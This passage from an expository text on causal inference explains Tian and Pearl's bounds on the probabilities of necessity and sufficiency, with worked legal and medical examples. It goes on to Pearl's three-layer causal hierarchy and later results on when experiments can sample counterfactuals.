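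The second line uses consistency: for unexposed people, the outcome without exposure is the outcome they had. Subtracting it from the first leaves P(x, y) − P(x, y_{x'}). Both of these terms include the exposed people who would have the effect either way. They cancel, so

P(y) − P(y_{x'}) = P(x, y, y'_{x'}) − P(x, y', y_{x'}).

If the effect is a disease, the first term on the right is the proportion of people whom exposure harmed, and it equals P(x, y) PN. The second is the proportion whom exposure protected. Nobody can observe either group directly, but the second proportion cannot be negative. Dropping it gives a lower bound:

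PN ≥ [P(y) − P(y_{x'})] / P(x, y).

For an upper bound, note that the people harmed are among the exposed people who would be well without exposure. Those make up the proportion P(y'_{x'}) − P(x', y'). Jin Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation: Bounds and identification* (2000), give the full bounds on PN:

max{0, [P(y) − P(y_{x'})] / P(x, y)} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, [P(y'_{x'}) − P(x', y')] / P(x, y)}.

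Their bounds on PNS have more parts. PNS cannot be negative, and it is at least as large as each of these differences:

- P(y_x) − P(y_{x'}), the effect of exposure in the trial
- P(y) − P(y_{x'}), how much rarer the effect would be if no one were exposed
- P(y_x) − P(y), how much more common it would be if everyone were exposed

Four upper limits also apply:

- PNS is at most P(y_x), because everyone it counts would have the effect with exposure.
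- It is at most P(y'_{x'}), because none of them would have the effect without exposure.
- It is at most P(x, y) + P(x', y'), because each of them either was exposed and has the effect or was unexposed and lacks it.
- It exceeds the trial's difference, P(y_x) − P(y_{x'}), by exactly the proportion of people whom exposure would protect. That proportion is at most P(x, y') + P(x', y), because such people lack the effect if exposed and have it if not.

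Tian and Pearl found these bounds by linear programming. The unknowns are eight probabilities, one for each combination of whether a person was exposed, whether they would have the outcome if exposed, and whether they would have it if unexposed. The data fix certain sums of these probabilities, and the program finds the smallest and largest PN or PNS that those sums allow. The bounds are therefore sharp, which means no one can narrow them without further data or assumptions.

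One such assumption is monotonicity, which means that exposure never prevents the effect in anyone. The protected group is then empty, and the lower bound on PN becomes its exact value. PNS becomes P(y_x) − P(y_{x'}), which a trial alone can estimate. The assumption is partly testable, since it implies P(y_x) ≥ P(y) ≥ P(y_{x'}). If the data violate these inequalities, either exposure protects some people or the trial and the observational study sampled different populations.

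Exogeneity is the absence of confounding: how people would respond to exposure is independent of whether they were exposed. Then P(y_x) = P(y | x) and P(y_{x'}) = P(y | x'), so observational data can stand in for a trial. Under both assumptions, the numerator P(y) − P(y | x') equals P(x) [P(y | x) − P(y | x')]. Dividing by P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) gives

PN = [P(y | x) − P(y | x')] / P(y | x) = 1 − 1/RR,

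where RR, the relative risk, is P(y | x) / P(y | x'). Epidemiologists call this the excess risk ratio and often treat it as the share of exposed cases that the exposure caused. Tian and Pearl showed what that reading takes for granted:

| Assumptions | Trial or observational data alone | Both kinds of data |
|---|---|---|
| Exogeneity and monotonicity | PN equals the excess risk ratio | the same |
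| Exogeneity only | PN is at least the excess risk ratio | the same |
| Monotonicity only | PN can be anything from 0 to 1 | PN has an exact value |
| Neither | PN can be anything from 0 to 1 | the bounds above |

Courts have often treated a relative risk of 2 as the threshold for liability. If there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that PN exceeds 0.5, with or without monotonicity. Without monotonicity, however, PN can exceed 0.5 even when the relative risk is below 2, so the rule can reject valid claims.

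The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark objected that population figures don't account for the plaintiff's particular characteristics, and argued that a court should look at people who share them. Tian and Pearl reply that a complete description of a person settles how they would respond, so accounting for every characteristic would make every PN either 0 or 1. They interpret the legal standard as requiring courts to use the most specific characteristics for which reliable data exist.

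### Leukaemia after the Nevada tests

Pearl applies the formulas to leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah, who were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. He adapted the figures from a statistics textbook for lawyers:

| | High exposure | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Died of leukaemia | 30 | 16 |
| Survived | 69,130 | 59,010 |

The risk of death was 30/69,160 (about 0.000434) with high exposure and 16/59,026 (about 0.000271) with low exposure, a relative risk of 1.60. Under exogeneity and monotonicity, PN is about 0.375, so it does not exceed the 0.5 threshold for "more probable than not". PNS and PS are both about 0.00016, so high exposure would have killed roughly one in 6,000 of the children who survived with low exposure.

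Without monotonicity, PN lies anywhere from 0.375 to 1. At the low-exposure rate, about 19 of the highly exposed children would have died. Radiation therefore caused about 11 of the 30 actual deaths if it protected nobody, and all 30 if it saved all 19 of those children. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland argued that radiation might benefit some people, since doctors use it to treat cancer. This matters for a claimant, because each death that radiation prevented implies one more that it caused. If it saved even four of the 19 children, it caused more than half of the 30 deaths. However, radiation's use against existing cancers is weak evidence that fallout prevents fatal leukaemia in children.

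Exogeneity is also open to doubt here, because terrain and altitude may affect exposure both to fallout and to cosmic radiation, another possible cause of leukaemia. Pearl proposes estimating P(y_{x'}) by adjusting for such factors and using the general formula for PN, which does not require exogeneity.

### The drug lawsuit

Pearl gives a hypothetical example in which Mr A dies after taking a drug to relieve a symptom, and his family sues the manufacturer, blaming the drug. The manufacturer cites a trial in which the drug barely raised the death rate. The family answers that Mr A, unlike the people in the trial, chose to take the drug, and produces data on patients who chose for themselves whether to take it.

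| | Trial: drug | Trial: no drug | Chose the drug | Did not choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

The excess risk ratio from the trial is (0.016 − 0.014)/0.016 = 0.125, which favours the manufacturer. In the observational data the drug even looks protective, since far fewer users than non-users died. But the two sources together give P(y) = 30/2,000 = 0.015, P(y_{x'}) = 0.014 and P(x, y) = 2/2,000 = 0.001. The lower bound on PN is

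(0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1.

The drug certainly killed Mr A, and this conclusion does not depend on assuming monotonicity. In the trial, 14 in every 1,000 people died without the drug. At that rate, 28 of the 2,000 people in the observational study would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of these deaths, so none of the users would have died without the drug, including the two who did die. The trial alone does not show this because its results average over everyone, including the terminally ill patients who avoid the drug when free to choose.

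Pearl chose extreme numbers, and the conclusion depends heavily on their being exact. If 15 people had died in the trial's control group instead of 14, the lower bound would fall from 1 to 0, and PN could take any value from 0 to 1. If 13 had died, the trial and observational data would be inconsistent.

In *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) calculate that 1,921 people in a trial and as many in an observational study are enough to estimate the upper bound on PNS to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the true probabilities. An earlier rule required 6,147 in the trial. In the new paper's simulations, the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 people, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average.

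Bounding PN can take far more data when the outcome is rare, because the bounds are calculated by dividing by P(x, y). In the lawsuit, this multiplies any error in P(y_{x'}) by 1,000. Even with exact observational frequencies, estimating the lower bound to within 0.05 would take a control group of about 21 million people.

### Narrowing the bounds

Information about other variables can narrow the bounds even without assuming monotonicity. If researchers have data on a characteristic that exposure does not affect, such as age, they can compute the bounds for each group and average them, weighted by group size. The averaged bounds are never wider than those for the whole population and can be much narrower.

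*General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) extends this method to exposures and outcomes with more than two values. An invented example about a drug to prevent diabetes considers the proportion of people who would stay healthy with regular use, develop prediabetes with occasional use and develop diabetes with no use. The overall data allow any proportion from 0 to 0.551, but including family history lowers the upper limit to 0.033. The limit falls because, in each family-history group, one of the three outcomes occurs in only 1 in 30 people at the corresponding level of use. The overall data hide these low rates by averaging over the groups, since the rare outcome is different in each one. Among people with no family history, for instance, only 6 of 180 non-users developed diabetes.

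Researchers often know only part of the causal graph, or have data on each characteristic from a separate study. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, add each known fact to Tian and Pearl's optimisation as a constraint. They tested the method on 1,000 simulated distributions with one confounder and one mediator, a variable through which exposure affects the outcome. The average width of the PNS interval was 0.283 with Tian and Pearl's bounds, 0.242 after adding the confounder and 0.231 after adding the mediator as well. The mediator narrowed the interval in only 245 of the 1,000 cases. It also makes the optimisation nonlinear, so a solver may stop before it reaches the true minimum or maximum and return an interval that is too narrow.

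For continuous outcomes, even monotonicity usually leaves PN undetermined. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds, so that PN is the probability that an outcome above the higher threshold with treatment would have been below the lower one without treatment. Monotonicity restricts the direction of the effect but not its size, so it determines this probability only if the two thresholds coincide. For outcomes with ordered levels, 2025 work cited in the paper obtained an exact answer by assuming that treatment never raises anyone by more than one level.

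Chaoge and colleagues applied their bounds to 4,642 births in Pennsylvania, assuming that the mothers' recorded characteristics account for all confounding. For a non-smoker whose baby weighed at least 3,000 grams, the probability that the baby would have weighed under 2,500 grams had she smoked is between 0.063 and 0.143. If smoking never increases birth weight, the upper limit falls to 0.088.

### Can data reveal joint responses?

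PN depends on the joint probability of a person's outcomes with and without exposure. No one can observe both outcomes, and Dawid objected that assigning them a joint probability is therefore illegitimate. Pearl replies that in a structural model the case u determines both outcomes, each through its own submodel, so P(u) gives their joint probability.

He also argues that counterfactuals have testable content. Someone who measures the current and voltage in a resistor can use Ohm's law to work out what the voltage would have been at a different current. If the resistor stays the same, this is a prediction about the next measurement. Likewise, if a patient's susceptibility is stable, PS is the risk of starting a drug. In the lawsuit example, a surviving non-user who started the drug would face a risk of death between 0.002 and 0.031.

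Pearl's first reply establishes that the joint probability has a meaning within a model, but leaves open whether data can determine it. Usually they cannot, so Tian and Pearl derive bounds. In the lawsuit, however, data do determine PN, so Dawid's premise that no one sees both outcomes does not make PN unknowable. A remaining weakness is that the bounds assume each person has a definite outcome under each exposure. If chance still plays a part once every background variable is fixed, a model may specify only each person's risk with and without exposure. Pearl points out that PN then has no unique value.

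### Timing and overdetermination

Robins and Greenland also distinguished between whether a disease occurs by a certain time and when it occurs. Suppose that exposure kills a worker at 50 who would otherwise have died of the same disease at 60. If y means "died by 65", the exposure was not necessary for y, although it shortened the worker's life by ten years. Pearl responds by restricting PN to events within a stated period. That keeps the definition clear, but a court using PN must then choose the period, and the choice can decide the case.

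The firing squad raises a more basic difficulty, because a test based on PN alone would clear both riflemen of a death that they plainly caused. Suppose that the court orders the execution with probability 1/2 and that both riflemen obey the captain. If A fired and the prisoner died, there was an order, so B's shot would have killed him anyway and A's shot has a PN of 0. By symmetry, B's shot also has a PN of 0. The excess risk ratio is 1 and so differs from PN, because the captain's signal confounds the relation between A's shot and the prisoner's death. If A did not fire and the prisoner lived, there was no order, and a shot from A would have killed him, so PS is 1.

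PN therefore does not measure actual causation, the relation between a particular event and what in fact brought it about. Hitchcock (2021) notes in *Pearl on Actual Causation* that writers have known since at least 1925 that the "but for" test fails in such cases. For example, it fails if Suzy breaks a window with a stone while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she does not. Lewis proposed that a cause need only be linked to its effect by a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before. This handles the example, because the breakage depends on the stone's flight and the flight depends on Suzy's throw, but it does not help when two stones hit the window at the same time.

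Adding PS does not solve the problem either. Pearl describes a lamp that lights when either of two switches is on. Turning on the first switch also disconnects the second, so when both are on, only the first is lighting the lamp. But the lamp responds to the switches just as it would if they were wired symmetrically, and PN and PS depend only on that response. To tell the switches apart, we need the equations for the wiring between them and the lamp. Pearl's definitions of actual causation, which he developed partly with Halpern, use those equations.

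## The Pearl Causal Hierarchy: what observation and experiment leave open

Even exact records and a perfect trial can usually narrow the probability of necessity only to a range. Pearl had long sorted causal questions into three levels, which he called seeing, doing and imagining, and argued that information from one level cannot in general answer questions at a higher one. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues defined the levels exactly, proved a general version of this claim and named the three levels the Pearl Causal Hierarchy.

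### Three languages for one model

Pearl's short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* illustrates the levels with everyday questions. A shop's sales records show whether people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but not what would happen if the shop doubled the price, because customers might then behave differently. An experiment with the new price would answer that question, but even then the shop could not go back and charge the lower price to the customers who paid the higher one.

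| Layer | Activity | Typical question | Basic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, associational | seeing | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | P(y) |
| 2, interventional | doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | P(y_x) |
| 3, counterfactual | imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | P(y_x, z_w) |

Bareinboim and colleagues define a formal language for each layer by the terms it allows. Layer 1 allows P(y), the probability that Y equals y. Layer 2 adds P(y_x), the probability that Y would equal y if someone set X to x. Layer 3 adds P(y_x, z_w), the probability that, in the same case, Y would equal y if X were set to x and Z would equal z if W were set to w. Statements in each language compare sums and products of its terms, and can combine such comparisons using "and", "or" and "not". For example, "X and Y are independent" is a layer 1 statement, and "three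 quarters of patients would survive if everyone were treated" is a layer 2 statement.

The probability of sufficiency, P(y_x | x', y'), belongs to layer 3 because its numerator when written as a ratio, P(y_x, x', y'), combines an outcome under intervention with facts from the actual world. In layer 2, all variables in a term must be under the same intervention.

A structural causal model gives every term in the three languages a value by summing P(u) over the cases u where the events in the term hold. Layer 2 is the special case of layer 3 with a single intervention, and layer 1 is the special case of layer 2 with no intervention.

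### One drug, three answers

In an invented example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps them but kills everyone else who takes it:

| | Share of patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 25% | 100% | 70% |
| Not resistant | 75% | 0% | 30% |

Doctors cannot see resistance, but they can see hypertension, which occurs in 95% of resistant patients and in no one else. They give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without it.

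At layer 1, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. The drug looks beneficial because most of the people who took it were resistant. At layer 2, 25% would survive if everyone had to take the drug, compared with 40% if nobody took it.

A layer 3 question is whether the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. They make up 0.483 of the population, and the drug would have saved only the resistant ones among them, who make up 0.0105 of the population. The probability is therefore 0.0105/0.483, or about 0.02. Among untreated patients who survived, about 0.11 would also have survived with the drug. The doctors were thus mostly right to withhold it from the untreated patients, even though the drug looks good in a comparison of observed survival rates and bad in a trial.

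### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

These answers came from a fully specified model. To show that experiments cannot replace such a model, Bareinboim and colleagues adapt a pair of models from *Causality*. These models use the same two mechanisms as the example of the rifleman who either ignores the captain or tosses a coin to decide whether to obey him.

Let X = 1 mean that a patient takes a treatment and Y = 1 that the patient survives. Both models have two independent fair coins, U1 and U2, as background variables, and both set X = U1. In the "indifferent" model, Y = U2, so treatment makes no difference. In the "matching" model, Y = 1 exactly when X = U2, so each patient survives under one option and dies under the other. In the table, Y_0 is the outcome without treatment, Y_1 is the outcome with treatment, and each row has probability 1/4.

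| X | U2 | Indifferent: Y | Y_0 | Y_1 | Matching: Y | Y_0 | Y_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Observation cannot distinguish the models, because every combination of X and Y has probability 1/4 in both. A trial cannot either, since half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive in both models. If we intervene on Y, X still takes each value with probability 1/2 in both. The models therefore agree on every statement in layers 1 and 2.

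Only the third row fits a patient who took the treatment and died. The probability that this patient would have survived without treatment is 0 in the indifferent model and 1 in the matching model.

The matching model also represents a coin bet that Pearl described in 1999, which works like the $10,000 guess. X is the player's call, U2 is the coin, and Y = 1 means the player wins.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

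This pair proves that layer 2 sometimes fails to determine layer 3. To find out how often this happens, Bareinboim and colleagues define when the difference between two layers disappears. Layer 3 "collapses" to layer 2 in a given model if every other model with the same modelled variables that agrees with it on all layer 2 statements also agrees with it on all layer 3 statements. Collapse of layer 2 to layer 1 is defined in the same way.

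Layer 3 can collapse into layer 2. For example, let X be a fair coin and let Y = X. Experiments show that Y is always 1 when someone sets X to 1 and always 0 when someone sets X to 0. Every individual case must then have Y_1 = 1 and Y_0 = 0, so layer 3 adds nothing to the experimental results.

According to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the models in which any collapse occurs have measure zero. The proof groups models that agree on all of layer 3 and represents each group by a list of probabilities, which is a point in a high-dimensional space. A set has measure zero if it has no volume in that space, just as a line has no area in a square. Models with a collapse exist, but the probability of drawing one at random from any smooth distribution over this space is 0.

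Layer 2 never collapses to layer 1, and the proof has two cases. If the variables in a model depend on each other, one can build another model in which a single background variable produces the same observed pattern and no modelled variable influences any other. If no variable influences another, one can add an influence that never shows in observational data. For example, let U1 and U2 again be two fair coins, and let X = 1 when U1 = U2. Let Y = 1 when U1 = 1, and also when X = 1, U1 = 0 and U2 = 1. Without intervention, the second condition for Y is never met, because X is 0 whenever the coins differ. X and Y therefore look like independent coin tosses in observational data, but forcing X to be 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from 1/2 to 3/4.

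For layers 2 and 3, the proof changes how potential outcomes are paired within individuals while keeping every experimental result the same. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a small example. Nobody is treated, half the population would recover with or without treatment, and the other half would recover in neither case. The example then changes a small share ε of the population from each half, so that those from the first half would recover only if treated and those from the second only if untreated. Half the population would still recover if everyone were treated, and half if nobody were, but the probability of necessity and sufficiency has risen from 0 to ε.

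Ibeling and Icard also state a condition under which such a change is possible. Where X comes first in the causal order, it is enough that some of the untreated recover and some do not, and that some of them would recover if treated and some would not. The corresponding condition for PN concerns the treated, and it explains why PN was exactly 1 in the drug lawsuit. None of the drug's users would have died without the drug, so their outcomes without it did not vary and could be paired with their actual outcomes in only one way.

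### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem concerns whole layers, so data from lower layers can still determine some individual layer 3 quantities. Shpitser and Pearl point out that this is always so for P(y_x | x'), the probability that people who did not receive x would have had outcome y under it, provided that X has only two values. By consistency,

P(y_x) = P(x, y) + P(y_x | x') P(x').

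A trial estimates the left side, and records give P(x, y) and P(x'), so the only unknown is P(y_x | x'). In the drug example, it is (0.25 − 0.215)/0.71, or about 0.05. Records and a trial would therefore be enough to show that about 5% of the untreated patients would have survived with the drug, whereas 32% survived without it.

The same data do not determine the probability that the drug would have saved an untreated patient who died, but they do limit it. At most 0.035 of the population went untreated and would have survived with the drug, so the probability is at most 0.035/0.483, or about 0.07. The drug would therefore have saved few of these patients. The true probability in the model is 0.02.

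Assumptions can narrow the answer further. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not show causal inference to be impossible in general, since much of the field studies which assumptions allow researchers to move up a layer. A causal graph with no arrow from X to Y would settle the two-model example, because it rules out the matching model. If the graph has the arrow and nothing more is known about the equation for Y, the probability that the patient would have survived could be anything from 0 to 1.

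### Axioms for the three layers

Ibeling and Icard (2020), in *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy*, give a sound and complete set of axioms for each layer's language, meaning that one can derive a statement from the axioms if and only if it is true in every structural model without feedback. The axioms for layer 1 cover logic, probability and arithmetic. Layer 3 adds the logic of interventions, which includes effectiveness, and a rule that no chain of influence can return to its starting point. Layer 2 needs its own version of this rule because its terms cannot combine outcomes from different interventions. A computer can decide whether a statement is valid using memory that grows only polynomially with the statement's length.

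Their sample derivation shows how assumptions carry an inference from layer 1 to layer 2. Suppose that X affects Y only through Z, and that an unobserved factor influences both X and Y but not Z. The derivation splits P(y_x) according to the value z that Z would take under x:

1. The probability of each z under the intervention is P(z | x), since nothing confounds X and Z.
2. Once Z is z, X has no further effect on Y, so the remaining factor is P(y_z).
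3. Adjusting for X gives P(y_z) = Σ_x' P(y | x', z) P(x').

The result is

P(y_x) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x' P(y | x', z) P(x').

Every term on the right comes from observational data. The assumptions behind the three steps are layer 2 statements, as we would expect from the theorem. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out".

### Can experiments verify the assumptions?

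Getting from layer 2 to layer 3 requires assumptions. Ibeling and Icard proved that no experiment can verify any assumption strong enough to determine all counterfactual probabilities, or even just the probabilities of causation.

A hypothesis counts as verifiable here if there are tests on ever larger samples whose probability of accepting it approaches 1 when it is true, and whose probability of wrongly accepting it stays below a fixed limit. Such tests exist only if the hypothesis, when true, would remain true after any sufficiently small change in the probabilities. The hypothesis of collapse fails this requirement because models without a collapse lie arbitrarily close to any model with one. Collapse is therefore unverifiable, even for a researcher who can perform every possible experiment and knows the order of the variables in time.

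In the example where Y always equals X, a million trials without an exception would still allow for one person in a billion who responds differently. This would matter little in practice, because the bounds on the probabilities of causation would still be very narrow. The result matters more for an assumption such as monotonicity, which can replace a wide range with a single number. Data can satisfy every inequality that monotonicity implies without showing that it is true.

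### Doubts about the upper layers

Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that some critics question whether the upper layers mean anything, citing the philosopher Tim Maudlin on layer 2 and Dawid on layer 3. They answer that all three layers exist once one accepts that some structural model represents the system, whether or not anyone knows the model.

This does little to answer Dawid, who rejects the premise that background variables settle each person's outcome under every treatment. He could even use the two-model proof to argue that if no observation or experiment could ever distinguish the indifferent model from the matching one, perhaps there is no fact about which is correct. The theorem cannot refute him because it is about structural models, which include the variables he rejects.

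A better answer gives independent grounds for a particular mechanism. Under the rules of the coin bet, a player wins by matching the coin, so it is a fact that a losing player would have won with the other call. Doctors rarely know the mechanism for a patient this well, so Dawid's doubt has more force in medicine. Doubts about layer 2 are easier to answer, at least for variables that people can set, because a randomised trial samples from that layer directly.

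### Sampling counterfactuals by experiment

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) showed that experiments can draw samples from some layer 3 distributions. Dawid's further claim in 2000 that one can never, by definition, observe counterfactuals is therefore too broad.

An ordinary trial replaces each person's choice of treatment with a random one, so nobody learns what the person would have chosen. In 2015 Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl described experiments that record each person's natural choice just before randomising the treatment. These experiments give joint samples of the natural choice X and the outcome Y_x under the assigned treatment x, whose joint distribution belongs to layer 3. With two treatments, one could calculate the same distribution from an ordinary trial and observational records, but with three or more, the experiment generally adds information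 that those two sources lack.

Raghavan and Bareinboim extend the idea by randomising the value of X that a particular mechanism receives, while leaving X itself unchanged. In their example, a program issues speeding tickets from camera footage, and auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours. Colour could also affect speeding itself, perhaps because other drivers react differently to a red car. The auditors therefore edit the footage so that a blue car looks red. The program's response shows whether it would have ticketed a red car driven exactly as the blue one was. In the graph they consider, even randomly assigning cars to drivers could not reveal this.

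In another example, one program screens college applicants for admission and another for scholarships. The college wants to know whether an applicant who passed the first and failed the second would still have been refused a scholarship if they had been of another race. To find out, it can give the two programs copies of the same CV under names that suggest different races. In simulations, about half of 1,000 pairs of programs trained with layer 2 measures of fairness still had a disparity above 5 percentage points. Programs trained with the counterfactual measure nearly always kept the disparity within that limit. The method assumes that only the name reveals race, so it would fail if, for instance, an address also did.

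The limits of such experiments follow from the assumption that each individual can go through each mechanism only once. Suppose that experimenters can separately randomise the value that every variable sends to each variable it directly influences. They can then sample a layer 3 distribution if and only if it does not require two versions of the same variable, either among the outcomes or among the variables that lead to them. For example, if both of the college's programs worked from a single summary of the CV, the experiment would be impossible because it would need two versions of that summary, one for each name.

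No experiment of this kind can sample Y_x and Y_x' together, or Y_x together with X and Y, so these experiments cannot determine the probabilities of causation. The assumption holds better for patients than for software, because if the college can restore a program to its earlier state and run it again on the same CV with another name, it can see both outcomes.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) adopts the same criterion and separates a counterfactual's meaning from whether anyone can measure it. A structural model defines the quantity even if no available experiment can sample it. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, study which other counterfactuals researchers can calculate once they have some layer 3 data.

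### Layers between 2 and 3

*A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim) defines two intermediate layers because experiments can reach part of layer 3. In its example, diet X affects both body mass index Z and cholesterol Y.

| Layer | What the experimenter can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | assign a diet | P(Z_x, Y_x) |
| 2.25 | record the diet a person would have chosen, then assign one | P(X, Z_x, Y_x) |
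| 2.5 | also let Z and Y respond to different diets | P(X, Z_x, Y_x') |
| 3 | in general, no experiment is possible | P(Y_x, Y_x') |

Layer 2.5 requires a way to send different values of X to different mechanisms. This is easy with names on a CV but hard to imagine for a diet.

The new layers also let researchers choose weaker assumptions. A causal graph implies different things when interpreted at different layers. If diet is the only link between body mass index and cholesterol, then at layer 2.25 the graph implies that X, Z_x and Y_x are independent, which an experiment could test. At layer 3 it also implies that the pair (Z_x, Z_x') is independent of the pair (Y_x, Y_x'), which no such experiment could test directly, since nobody can observe either pair. Yang and Bareinboim show that a restricted form of the counterfactual calculus derives everything the graph implies within layers 2.25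 and 2.5. A researcher whose question falls within these layers can therefore rely on assumptions that experiments could refute, but the probability of necessity and sufficiency lies outside both layers.
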